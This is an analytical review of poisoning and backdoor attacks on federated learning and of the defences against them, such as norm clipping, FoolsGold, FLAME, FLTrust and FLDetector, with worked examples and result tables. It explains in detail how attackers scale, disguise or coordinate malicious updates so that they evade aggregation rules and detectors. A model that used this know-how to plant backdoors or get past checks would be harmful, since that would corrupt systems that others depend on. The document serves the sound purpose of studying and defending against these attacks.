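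The *FedGraM* experiments used 500 clients, with 50 drawn in each round. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they tested three published untargeted attacks with different shares of malicious clients. With 15% malicious clients, FedGraM reached 72.6% to 73.9% accuracy, while the trimmed mean reached 48.8% to 57.5%. With 5%, the trimmed mean reached 65.6% to 70.7%, and FedGraM's accuracy hardly changed. However, with 10% malicious clients and one of the attacks, another defense that also uses server-held data scored 74.4%, compared with FedGraM's 73.7%.

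Two choices in these tests favour the defence. The figures are the highest accuracy the model reached at any time during training, so they don't show damage that came after the peak. The server's examples also came from the clients' own data, so they match it more closely than most real servers' examples would. The fixed cut of 30% removes 15 of the 50 models in a round, although only about five are malicious in the default setting. A typical round therefore discards the models of at least ten honest clients, possibly including those whose data cover few classes.

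The server in federated learning normally has no data, so even ten photographs have to be collected. *FedGraM* suggests two ways to get them. One of the data owners can act as the server and collect the examples itself, which is plausible for a group of hospitals or banks if the others trust that member to run the training. Alternatively, all clients can contribute to a shared public set, but they would then have to publish some of the data that federated learning was meant to keep private, and an attacker could contribute too. Either way, the set may lack some classes. A root dataset used to produce a whole reference update, as in FLTrust or BR-DRAG, needs to represent the learning task more fully than one example per class does, and someone has to check it.

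The reference also has its own bias. Suppose a hospital group builds its root dataset from adult patients and one honest member treats only children. If that member's update points away from the reference, FLTrust gives it a weight of zero, even if updates from many other honest hospitals agree with it.

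## The view that hidden, targeted attacks matter most

Robust aggregation protects a model's performance on ordinary data, which a backdoor hardly affects. Some researchers therefore treat targeted attacks as the more urgent problem and design defences specifically for them. Their main reason is that these attacks are hard to detect. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) argues that untargeted attacks are easier to detect because they lower accuracy on the main task, whereas defenders may not know in advance what a backdoor attacker wants.

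### Whether untargeted damage is easier to see

An operator with some test examples can measure overall accuracy after every round. If accuracy collapses, the operator can stop training and return to an earlier model. But this test won't reveal a backdoor unless the test set happens to contain the trigger. To look for the backdoor directly, the operator would have to guess which of countless possible features the attacker chose as the trigger.

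This argument is convincing for attacks that wreck the model but is weaker for attacks that degrade it slowly. The loss of about five points in the FEMNIST example could just as well come from unusual client data, a badly chosen learning rate or too few rounds, so slow damage can be mistaken for ordinary poor training. Even so, an untargeted attacker has to keep the damage small to stay hidden, while a backdoor can work nearly every time without lowering overall accuracy.

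*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger et al., 2021) goes further and claims that a server can defeat untargeted attacks by checking the performance of the models that clients upload. This seems too optimistic. *FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) calls such checks impractical because the server has no access to the clients' data, and adds that they would miss backdoors anyway. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit et al., 2018) explains that a server should accept even models with low accuracy, since federated learning is meant to learn from small and unusual datasets. A filter strict enough to stop moderate untargeted damage would probably reject many honest clients too. Under secure aggregation, the server can't inspect individual models at all.

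Researchers also consider targeted attacks more important because of their consequences. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer mention a model that labels fraud as legitimate, and one that mistakes a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker would otherwise have to alter hundreds of billboards, but a backdoor in the model makes every car that runs it misread the advertisement.

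However, severity depends more on the application than on the type of attack. A five-point drop in a cancer classifier's accuracy could harm more patients than a backdoor that few inputs ever trigger. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) concede that their backdoors are unlikely to cause frequent errors or affect many users. They worry that the errors fall disproportionately on small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting. The case for putting targeted attacks first therefore depends mainly on how hard they are to detect.

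### Model replacement

Most experiments with the basic backdoor attacks date from 2018 to 2023 and used small networks, so they are historical background rather than tests of current systems. The simplest attack is to train on mislabelled examples and send the resulting update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this works poorly in federated learning, because averaging cancels most of the attacker's contribution and the rest soon disappears from the model.

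Model replacement avoids this problem by enlarging the attacker's update enough to survive averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them selected in each round, and had the attacker multiply its update by 100. The attacker's images showed cars with one chosen feature, such as green paint or racing stripes, labelled as birds. Each batch of 64 contained 20 of these images and 44 ordinary ones, so that the model would still classify ordinary images correctly. A single attacker, selected once, immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without changing main-task accuracy. Under the same conditions, data poisoning alone failed to insert the backdoor.

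Success then declined as honest clients kept training, and the rate of decline depended on the backdoor. Cars in front of a striped wall made a more durable trigger than green cars, probably because honest clients' images looked more like the green cars. The reason was clearer in a word-prediction model, where word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, made up 94% of the weights. Clients updated only the embeddings of words in their own data, so few honest clients ever changed the weights that stored a backdoor on a rare phrase.

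In the word-prediction experiment, which had about 80,000 clients, eight attackers were enough for the backdoor to succeed half the time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say data poisoning would need far more, but they put the number at 400 in one place and at 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, in another.

A greatly enlarged update is easy to spot, so they also developed a way to hide it. During training, the attacker minimises

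$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on the ordinary and backdoor examples, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the model would look to the server's detector. A lower $\alpha$ gives more weight to hiding. Against a detector that checks only size, the attacker can simply train without restriction and enlarge the update up to the permitted limit.

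These experiments favoured the attacker by giving it every training image with the backdoor feature. Sun and colleagues also let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 writers and tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. The attack became much less effective when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious, and targeting more writers also made it harder. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) judges model replacement less realistic than poisoning over many rounds, although the backdoor may fade if only one client takes part.

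### Backdoors on rare inputs

Wang and colleagues reasoned that if honest clients erase a backdoor by training on correct examples of the same inputs, the attacker should choose inputs that honest clients hardly ever have. They call a set of examples $p$-edge-case if every input $x$ in it has probability $P(x) \le p$ for a small $p$ above zero. Their examples included Southwest Airlines planes, which don't occur in CIFAR-10, labelled as trucks, and sevens from old Swedish church records labelled as ones.

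They inserted these backdoors in three ways:

1. The attacker mixes rare and ordinary examples and runs the standard training software. The mixture matters, because the attack was weak with too few rare examples and also with nothing else.
2. The attacker controls the training and, after every few steps, pulls its model back to within a distance $\delta$ of the shared model, so that a size check doesn't notice it.
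3. The attacker also enlarges the update, as in model replacement, while keeping it within $\delta$.

With 0.5 to 1% of clients malicious, the backdoors worked in image, handwriting and text models. The attack remained fairly strong when honest clients held half of the rare examples with correct labels, but it weakened as their share grew. Wang and colleagues also tested it against norm clipping, weak noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median, with one attack every ten rounds. Attackers who controlled the training and tuned $\delta$ got past all five defenses. Krum even helped them, because when it selected the poisoned update, it discarded every honest one.

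On the image task, Krum did stop the version of the attack that used only poisoned data, but it also excluded honest clients, another instance of the heterogeneity problem. In one test, ten honest clients held correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of them. In another, Krum never selected an honest client with 588 correctly labelled images of planes from WOW, another airline, and the final model recognised those planes poorly.

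### How hard backdoors are to detect

Wang and colleagues back the argument from stealth with three mathematical results. The first connects backdoors to adversarial examples, inputs that someone alters slightly at the time of use to fool a normal model. Suppose alterations of size at most $\varepsilon$ can produce the wrong answers the attacker wants on a set $D_{\text{edge}}$ of rare inputs. Then a change to the weights $W_l$ of one layer can produce the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs, and leave the answers on ordinary training data alone, with

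$$\|W_l - W_l'\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the layer's activations, which is larger when the layer separates the examples well. If small alterations can fool a model, a small change in its weights may therefore be enough to give it a backdoor. The proof covers fully connected networks and requires the activations for all the examples to be linearly independent. So the layer must have at least as many neurons as there are examples, which is unrealistic for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

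The next result is that checking whether a network ever disagrees with the correct labelling is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The third shows how small a backdoor's territory can be. Imagine a network with $n$ inputs between 0 and 1 that behaves normally unless their average exceeds 3/4. If the inputs are uniformly random, the chance of this is at most $e^{-n/8}$. For a digit image with 784 pixels, that is below $10^{-42}$. Everywhere else the network's output is flat, so following its gradient gives no hint of where the backdoor lies. (The proof sketch by Wang and colleagues sets the threshold at 1/2, which half of all random inputs exceed, but any higher threshold repairs the argument.)

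These are worst-case results. They make it very unlikely that any detector could catch every possible backdoor, but real triggers are often small patches or visible features, and a test might still find most of them. The results do support the central claim that an operator can't rule out a backdoor by measuring accuracy, however many test examples it has.

### Splitting the trigger among several attackers

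An attacker who controls several clients can give each of them only part of the trigger. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), introduced in 2020, four clients each train on one small bar of a four-bar pattern, and the attacker later shows the model all four bars. The DBA paper reported that splitting the trigger was more effective and harder to detect than having one attacker use the complete pattern. Many later attacks built on the idea.

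The comparison changed two things at once, because DBA splits the trigger and uses four attackers instead of one. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a systematisation of this literature, reviewed 19 studies of attacks by several clients and found none that compared a split trigger with a complete one used by the same attackers. They then ran that comparison themselves. Their 875 training runs included three main set-ups: one attacker with the complete trigger, four attackers with the complete trigger, and four attackers with one piece each.

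Most of the advantage came from adding attackers. Additional attackers with the complete trigger raised the attack success rate in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset, network and number of attackers. When both versions were tuned equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points. In a setting modelled on the original DBA experiment, the split attack retained 8.5 points more success after 100 honest rounds than one attacker who struck once. But four attackers with the complete trigger retained 22.8 points more, and a single attacker who struck four times came within 6.1 points of them.

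Splitting can still help if the pieces are far apart. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the split attack was 9.6 points behind the complete trigger after 100 honest rounds when the bars were close together, as they usually are, but 16.6 points ahead when they were in the four corners of the image. Lian and colleagues also found that one piece of the pattern can be enough to trigger the attack. After split training, the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as all four together, compared with 19% after training on the complete trigger. A defender who tests only the complete pattern could therefore miss a piece that still works.

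Lian and colleagues tested only small patches in image classification, with five runs per configuration. The effect of adding attackers is large and consistent enough to be credible despite these limits, but the corner result needs to be replicated because they added that layout after seeing the main results.

### Norm clipping and noise

Backdoor defences usually exploit some trait that distinguishes a backdoor from honest training. For norm clipping, the trait is size. An attacker who wants to overcome many honest clients in one round has to send a large update, so the server shortens any update longer than a limit $M$:

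$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Delta_i\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{M}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right)$$

With equal weights and a server learning rate of 1, a client whose update is clipped to length $M$ can contribute at most $M/n$ to the average, and $f$ attackers together can contribute at most $fM/n$. Changing one client's update from one extreme to the opposite moves the average by at most $2M/n$. With 30 clients and a limit of 3, one attacker can move the model by at most 0.1 per round. If its backdoor requires a change of length 1, the attacker can succeed in one round without clipping by sending an update of length 30. With clipping, it needs at least ten rounds, and honest clients may undo some of the change in the meantime.

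Sun and colleagues tested these numbers on their handwriting task with one attacker in every round. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 largely stopped the backdoor and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 didn't stop the backdoor, but adding a little Gaussian noise to each weight weakened it further. The noise blurs small, precise changes, which a backdoor may depend on more than the main task does. Adding noise is a method from differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person's data from a model. Sun and colleagues added far less noise than privacy would require.

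The clipping bound applies to each round, so small malicious contributions can still add up over training if honest clients don't correct the model. They do correct it on common inputs, but they have no data to correct it with on rare ones. This helps explain why the backdoors of Wang and colleagues got past clipping only a year after Sun and colleagues had reported that clipping worked.

### Similarity weighting

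FoolsGold, a defence from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), exploits coordination instead. Fake clients that share one goal tend to send similar updates, while honest clients with different data send more varied ones. In simplified form it works as follows:

1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of these totals and notes each client's closest match.
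3. It reduces the score of a client that resembles a more suspicious one, so that honest clients don't suffer from a chance resemblance. This step is called pardoning.
4. It weights each client by 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.

If two fake clients have a similarity of 0.98, each starts with a weight of 0.02. An honest client whose highest similarity to any other client is 0.30 starts with 0.70. Rescaling raises the honest client's weight to 1 and gives the fakes about 0.03 each. The number of fakes doesn't matter, and *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* reports that the defence works even when they outnumber honest clients. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the rescaling step assumes at least one honest client.

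FoolsGold penalises clients that send similar updates, so it does not catch a lone attacker. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer point out that honest clients with similar data also send similar updates, and that penalising them can greatly reduce accuracy. Like momentum, FoolsGold works only if the same clients keep taking part.

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer tried to find a more specific signal in the last layer of the network, which has one output neuron per class. For each example, the error signal at neuron $i$ is

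$$\delta_i = p_i - y_i$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. If a model gives an image of a seven a probability of 0.8 for "seven", an honest client has an error of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 at that neuron. A client that relabels the image as a one has an error of +0.8, and its training pushes the neuron the other way. FL-Defender compares the clients' last-layer gradients by angle, compresses the table of similarities, and gives less weight to clients far from the centre of the result. The signal is clear for label flipping, but Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer expect it to be fainter for backdoors, because the attacker still labels its images without the trigger correctly.

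### Clustering, clipping and noise in FLAME

FLAME starts from the fact that an attacker can hide a backdoor's direction or its size, but only by making the attack weaker. Nguyen and colleagues therefore filter out updates with unusual directions, clip the long ones, and use noise against whatever is left. A round goes like this:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of client models. Enlarging an update doesn't help the attacker here, because Nguyen and colleagues compare only directions.
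2. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for one dense group with at least $n/2 + 1$ members. The server discards all models outside it.
3. The server measures each client's distance from the previous shared model and takes the median, $S_t$, over all clients, including those it discarded.
4. It clips the remaining updates to length $S_t$ and averages them.
5. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S_t$ to every weight.

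The large minimum cluster size defends against an attacker who plants several backdoors at once. Older defences split the models into two groups and discarded the smaller one, so models with a second backdoor could end up among the honest ones. The median limit shrinks as honest updates get shorter during training, and like any median, it resists a minority of attackers.

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that the noise removes backdoors, with $\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the parameters of differential privacy. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a stronger guarantee. The part of the proof about how clustering and clipping reduce the noise covers only linear models, so the case for neural networks rests on experiments. The amount of noise is a more serious problem. A conventional strong setting, $\varepsilon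 = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, gives $\lambda \approx 4.8$. In the network with 1,663,370 weights from the early federated learning experiments, the total noise would then be about 6,000 times as long as the clipping limit, which would make the model useless. A practical system has to choose a much larger $\varepsilon$, which weakens the guarantee, so the evidence for FLAME is experimental.

Lian and colleagues provide recent results on CIFAR-10, with four attackers among 100 clients and ten clients per round.

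| Defence | Main-task accuracy | Attack success, complete trigger | Attack success, split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping with noise | 86.6% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| FLAME | 81.5% | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| FLTrust | 86.5% | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 84.5% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The main-task accuracies are from the runs with the complete trigger. Clipping with mild noise preserved accuracy but didn't stop the backdoor. FLAME did much better against the backdoor, though it still admitted about a fifth of the malicious updates and had the lowest accuracy of the four. Multi-Krum, which was designed for arbitrary bad updates and not for backdoors, beat FLAME on both measures. On two simpler datasets, FLAME, FLTrust and Multi-Krum all kept attack success below 3%. The table weakens the idea that a hidden attack always calls for a specialised defence, but it doesn't establish a general ranking, because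 it covers only one family of triggers and attackers who did not adapt to the defence.

### Reversing weights that few clients agree on

The robust learning rate, from *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020), relies on a backdoor coming from only a few clients. For each weight, the server counts how many clients' updates would raise it and how many would lower it. If the difference reaches a threshold $\theta$, the server applies the average as usual. Otherwise it multiplies the step by −1.

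Suppose two of ten clients are attackers and $\theta = 4$. On one weight, eight clients push up and two push down. The difference of six is above $\theta$, so the server follows the average. On another weight, the honest clients split evenly, four up and four down, and both attackers push up hard enough to make the average positive. The difference is only two, which is below $\theta$, so the server lowers the weight and moves away from the backdoor.

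The method can work with any aggregation rule, but $\theta$ depends on a bound on the number of attackers. When clients' data are heterogeneous, honest clients disagree on many weights, so the server reverses useful changes. An attacker who knows the method could also send the opposite of the change it wants on a contested weight and let the server reverse it. Clipping would limit the effect of this attack but not prevent it.

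### Certified training

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) offers a guarantee for individual predictions, whereas other defences had been supported only by experiments. During training, the server clips the shared model's weights and adds noise. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the finished model and returns the class that most of them choose. If the vote is lopsided, a small change to the weights can't change the result. The paper works out how far a change in the attackers' training data could shift the weights, then uses this and the margin of the vote to calculate a radius, RAD, within which such a change can't alter the prediction.

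For each input, CRFL's certificate guarantees that the prediction is the same as it would have been without the backdoor, provided the magnitude of the total change to the training data is below a radius, RAD. This radius depends on the number of attackers, the share of examples they poison and the number of training rounds. The certificate therefore covers only small triggers, and it doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct, since a clean model can be wrong too.

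*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested this limit with an attack called F3BA. Adding enough noise to bring the trigger within the radius stopped the attack but severely reduced accuracy. CRFL gives a precise guarantee against weak triggers, but extending it to stronger ones makes the model much less useful.

### Pruning and replacing parts of the model

Pruning is meant to remove a backdoor after training. It relies on the idea that a backdoor uses neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), clients rank neurons by how inactive they are on local data. The server merges the rankings, removes neurons in that order, and uses validation data to decide when to stop.

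Rare but legitimate inputs may depend on the same neurons, so pruning could damage the model for the groups that Wang and colleagues worry about. They also doubt that a federated server can obtain clean data that represent all its clients. In the 2026 experiments, Lian and colleagues used 100 clean images for fine-pruning, which adds some retraining, and the backdoors survived. Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs possible triggers and trains the model to ignore them, reduced the complete trigger's success rate to between 12% and 58%, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. When the trigger was in the four corners, the success rate after Neural Cleanse was 58.4% for backdoors planted by split training and 35.4% for those planted by training on the complete pattern.

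*FedSurrogate* (2026) acts before aggregation and relies on the backdoor being concentrated in certain layers. When the server flags a client as malicious, it replaces only those layers with the corresponding ones from the most similar trusted client and keeps the rest of the flagged client's model. An honest client flagged by mistake still contributes something. But a backdoor spread over other layers would remain, and an attacker who knows which layers the server replaces has reason to use the others. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) similarly argued that most defences of the time worked only against well-known attacks, and that attackers who knew about the defences could get around them.

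## The view that only strong attacks can show whether a defence works

If attackers can get around a defence once they know how it works, tests with uninformed attackers reveal little about it. Some researchers therefore accept claims of robustness only up to the strongest attack tried so far, and expect anyone who proposes a defence to test it with adaptive attacks. Their best evidence is a series of untargeted attacks, published between 2019 and 2021, that defeated Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean, even though all four rules had proofs of robustness.

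### Hiding inside the honest spread

Robust rules limit the influence of updates that differ from the rest. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch and colleagues exploited the differences among honest updates. Their attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates, entry by entry, and all send $\mu + z\sigma$ for some modest $z$, positive or negative.

Suppose ten clients train a model with one weight, late in training, when honest updates vary a lot around a small mean. Seven honest clients send −1.2, −0.7, −0.4, 0.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, whose mean is 0.1. Three attackers each send −0.2. Only one honest update, 0.0, is closer to the honest mean than the attackers' updates are, so a server that discarded the updates farthest from that mean would remove six honest ones before any malicious ones. The last row of the table gives the result for this attack,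 and the other rows give the results for more extreme malicious updates.

| Each attacker sends | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2.93 | −0.55 | −0.58 | 0.0 |
| −1.1 | −0.26 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −1.1 |
| −0.2 | 0.01 | −0.2 | −0.15 | −0.2 |

The median is −0.2 because three honest clients happened to send even lower values, so six of the ten values, including the three attackers', are at or below −0.2. Baruch and colleagues choose $z$ from the numbers of honest and malicious clients so that the attackers can expect just enough honest clients to send more extreme values by chance. Krum selects −0.2 because the attackers' identical updates are one another's nearest neighbours. The plain average stays slightly positive, so in this case the robust rules do worse than no defence.

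An error of 0.3 is harmless in one round, but a constant bias accumulates. After 100 rounds like this one, the honest clients alone would have raised the weight by 10, whereas the median or Krum would have lowered it by 20.

Attackers gain most from making their updates look honest when the rule accepts or rejects whole updates. Krum rejects the attackers' updates when they send −10, but selects one when they send −1.1. The attackers' updates always affect the median and the trimmed mean, and an attacker targeting only these two rules does more damage by sending extreme values.

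### Why the theorems still hold

Krum's proof requires the server's step to point downhill on average, meaning its inner product with the true gradient must be positive. *Fall of Empires* (2019), by Cong Xie and colleagues, targets this requirement with an attack called inner-product manipulation, in which the attackers send $-\varepsilon g$, where $g$ is the mean of the honest gradients. The example above has $\varepsilon = 2$, since −0.2 is −2 × 0.1. When $g$ is small compared with the honest spread, $-\varepsilon g$ is also small and lies among the honest updates, but a server that follows it moves uphill.

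It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof applies only if the standard deviation of the honest gradients, multiplied by about 9.1 for ten clients, three of them attackers, is less than the length of the true gradient. In the example the standard deviation is 0.89, so the product is about 8.1. If the honest mean of 0.1 stands in for the true gradient, that is about 80 times too large.

The more general limit on robust aggregation leads to the same conclusion. With three bad clients out of ten, no rule can guarantee a squared error below three quarters of the honest spread, which here allows an error of about 0.77. The median's error of 0.3 is well below that, but it is three times the true step of 0.1. The attacks showed that training can easily enter conditions where the proofs, though still correct, guarantee very little.

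### Fitting the attack to the rule

An attacker who knows the server's rule can do better than guess a safe $z$. Fang and colleagues (2020) designed separate attacks for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. As Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, summarise the method, the attackers send

$$\mu - \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(\mu)$$

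and start with a large shift $\gamma$, halving it until the attack succeeds. In the example they might start at $\gamma = 2.4$ and send −2.3. Krum ignores this and returns 0.0. They halve $\gamma$ to 1.2 and send −1.1, which Krum selects. The error is now 1.2, four times as large as with −0.2.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021) improves on this in two ways. The attackers fit the direction of the shift to the data instead of using only the signs of the mean, and they search for the largest $\gamma$ that the rule will still accept. Attackers who don't know the rule can use a general version called Min-Max, which takes the largest shift that keeps the bad update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A related version, Min-Sum, limits the sum of the squared distances instead.

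Khan and colleagues compared the 2020 and 2021 attacks against the trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with 20% of clients malicious and very different data on each client. Accuracy was 86% without an attack, 59% under the 2020 attack and 51% under the 2021 attack. When the clients' data were more alike, the 2020 attack lowered accuracy only from 88% to 80%. The more honest clients' updates differ, the further malicious updates can deviate without standing out, and the optimised 2021 attack exploits this better. When Yang and colleagues reran the 2021 attack on CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy to 9% with Krum, about the same as random guessing, and to 31–35% with Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and the median.

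### Defeating FLDetector by keeping to its predictions

Attacks that hide among the other clients' updates prompted defences that look elsewhere. FLDetector (2022) compares each client with its own past. It works as follows:

1. The server predicts each client's next update from its last one, $\hat g_t = g_{t-1} + \hat H\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$. Here $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the latest change in the shared model, and $\hat H$ is an estimate, based on earlier rounds, of how gradients change when the weights do.
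2. It measures the distance between the prediction and the update the client actually sends. The average of these distances over recent rounds, after scaling, is the client's suspicion score.
3. A clustering method checks whether the scores fall into separate groups. If they do, the server removes the group with the higher average and restarts training.

To test it, Khan and colleagues designed an adaptive attack. A malicious client calculates the server's prediction of its update, then sends that prediction plus a harmful shift. The shift is as long as the average distance between predicted and actual updates across all clients, so the attacker's score looks ordinary. Suppose clients' updates typically differ from the predictions by 0.2, and the server predicts 0.9 for the attacker. The attacker sends 0.7. The next prediction starts from 0.7, so if the shared model has hardly changed, the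 attacker can now send 0.5. By the fifth round it is sending −0.1, though none of its updates has differed from the server's prediction by more than 0.2.

Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector on 32 combinations of dataset, training method and share of attackers. It missed at least some attackers in 30 of them and every attacker in 20. Eight of those 20 were on FEMNIST, where FLDetector had already missed every attacker in a simpler test, so those failures can't be attributed to the new attack. On the other datasets, it still missed every attacker in 12 of the 24 combinations.

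The false alarms were just as damaging. In a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 20% of the clients were malicious and each client contributed one gradient per round. FLDetector flagged 45% of the honest clients and none of the attackers. If a server with 100 clients removed those flagged, it would keep 44 honest clients and all 20 attackers, raising the attackers' share from 20% to 31%.

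Khan and colleagues estimated how these detection errors affect model accuracy under FedRecover, which rebuilds a poisoned model from stored updates after a detector has identified the attackers. When they set both error rates to 30%, the rebuilt model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% for a model that nobody had attacked.

### An attack framework for newer defences

Yang and colleagues turned the same principle into a general recipe. Most defences clip updates that are too long, discard those that are too far from the others, or do both. The attackers therefore start with the harmful update they would like to send and move it towards a typical honest one, but only as far as necessary:

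$$g^c = g^p + \gamma\,(g^b - g^p)$$

Here $g^p$ is the poisoned update, $g^b$ is an average of honest updates, and the attackers look for the smallest $\gamma$ that gets $g^c$ past the defence. If honest updates range from 0.9 to 1.2 and the poisoned update is 10, the attackers might move it to 1.2. It is then at most 0.3 from any honest update, which is also the largest distance between two honest updates.

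The attack depends on the defence. For FLAME, the attackers shorten the update to fit the clipping limit and rotate it until its angle to the honest updates is acceptable. MDAM averages the $n-f$ clients whose momentum messages lie closest together, so the attackers move theirs until the server selects them over some of the honest ones. The attackers have no tailored attack for FLDetector, so they use a general version that doesn't require knowing the defence's rule.

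The table shows the success of backdoor attacks on these three defences with 20% malicious clients. The baseline is DBA, the split-trigger attack. "Best informed" attackers know the rule and the honest updates, and "least informed" ones know neither.

| Defence | Dataset | DBA | Best informed | Least informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Fashion-MNIST | 19% | 96% | 74% |
| FLAME | CIFAR-10 | 27% | 79% | 63% |
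| FLAME | FEMNIST | 43% | 93% | 86% |
| MDAM | Fashion-MNIST | 1% | 99% | 45% |
| MDAM | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 81% | 80% |
| MDAM | FEMNIST | 68% | 89% | 78% |
| FLDetector | Fashion-MNIST | – | – | 100% |
| FLDetector | CIFAR-10 | – | – | 84% |
| FLDetector | FEMNIST | – | – | 73% |

The comparison with DBA exaggerates the gain somewhat, because the new attack used the complete trigger, which gets past FLAME more often. But the trigger alone probably doesn't explain the 79% on CIFAR-10, since Lian and colleagues measured only 28% for the complete trigger without any disguise. MDAM also resisted attacks better than the table suggests. On Fashion-MNIST, when 10% of clients were malicious, even the best-informed attackers succeeded only 1% of the time.

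Yang and colleagues tried untargeted attacks on a different defence, centred clipping. This defence doesn't clip an update whose length is at most $\tau$, so the attackers reverse as much of an honest update as that limit allows. On CIFAR-10 with $\tau = 10$ and 20% malicious clients, accuracy fell from 66% to 11%. With the same share of attackers, Baruch's method reduced it to 43% and Fang's to 21%.

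A tighter limit of $\tau = 0.1$ helped on Fashion-MNIST, where the new attack never brought accuracy below 73%, compared with 81% without an attack. But on CIFAR-10 the model reached only 12% accuracy even with no attacker present, because the limit also removed most of what honest clients had learned. The test doesn't refute the full method of Karimireddy and colleagues, because the version Yang and colleagues describe clips updates towards zero and leaves out momentum.

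### How much the attackers have to know

Defenders reply that many of these attackers are unrealistically well informed. The adaptive attack on FLDetector uses the prediction errors of every client, including the honest ones. The strongest versions of the earlier attacks also require the honest updates, which a real client never receives. (Whether attackers could control 20% of the clients at all is a separate objection.)

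Attackers have less need to know the honest updates because malicious clients can train honestly on their own data and use the results as a substitute. Yang and colleagues tested such attackers on FLAME with 20% malicious clients. Those who knew the rule but not the honest updates succeeded 93% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as fully informed attackers. Not knowing the rule reduced their success more, to 74% and 63%.

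Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, removed still more of the attackers' advantages. Their malicious clients don't know the rule, see no updates but their own, and never communicate. All of them run the same program, as phones infected by the same malware would. Each one works alone:

1. It trains honestly on its own data to get a normal update.
2. It looks at how much the shared model has changed in each round so far. For every weight it takes the median change and adds $\lambda$ times the median absolute deviation, which measures how much the changes typically vary.
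3. The length of the resulting list of numbers, $\mu$, is how far it can go without standing out. It shifts its normal update by that distance in the opposite direction.

If one weight changes by 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 over five rounds, the median change is 0.3 and the median deviation from it is 0.1. Mouri and colleagues used $\lambda = 4$, which gives a shift of 0.3 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.7. The method works because every client receives the shared model, and its successive versions eventually differ by about as much as honest updates do, so the attacker can estimate the spread of honest updates without seeing them.

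The next table gives the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when 20% of the 50 clients are malicious. In the Min-Max attack, the malicious clients share their updates with one another.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Loss under XFED | Loss under Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5% | 76.5 | 22.1 |
| Median | 82.4% | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 51.2 | 16.0 |
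| Multi-Krum | 81.6% | 21.9 | 20.6 |
| FoolsGold | 85.2% | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| FLAME | 84.3% | 67.5 | 28.4 |
| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.8 | 7.7 |

XFED did more damage than Min-Max to every defence in the table, although its attackers knew less. It wasn't always the strongest attack, since the median lost more to the method of Fang and colleagues (34.6 points) than to XFED. Mouri and colleagues also simulated 50,000 clients, drawing 500 in each round, and FLAME again lost 68 points to XFED on a dataset of handwritten characters.

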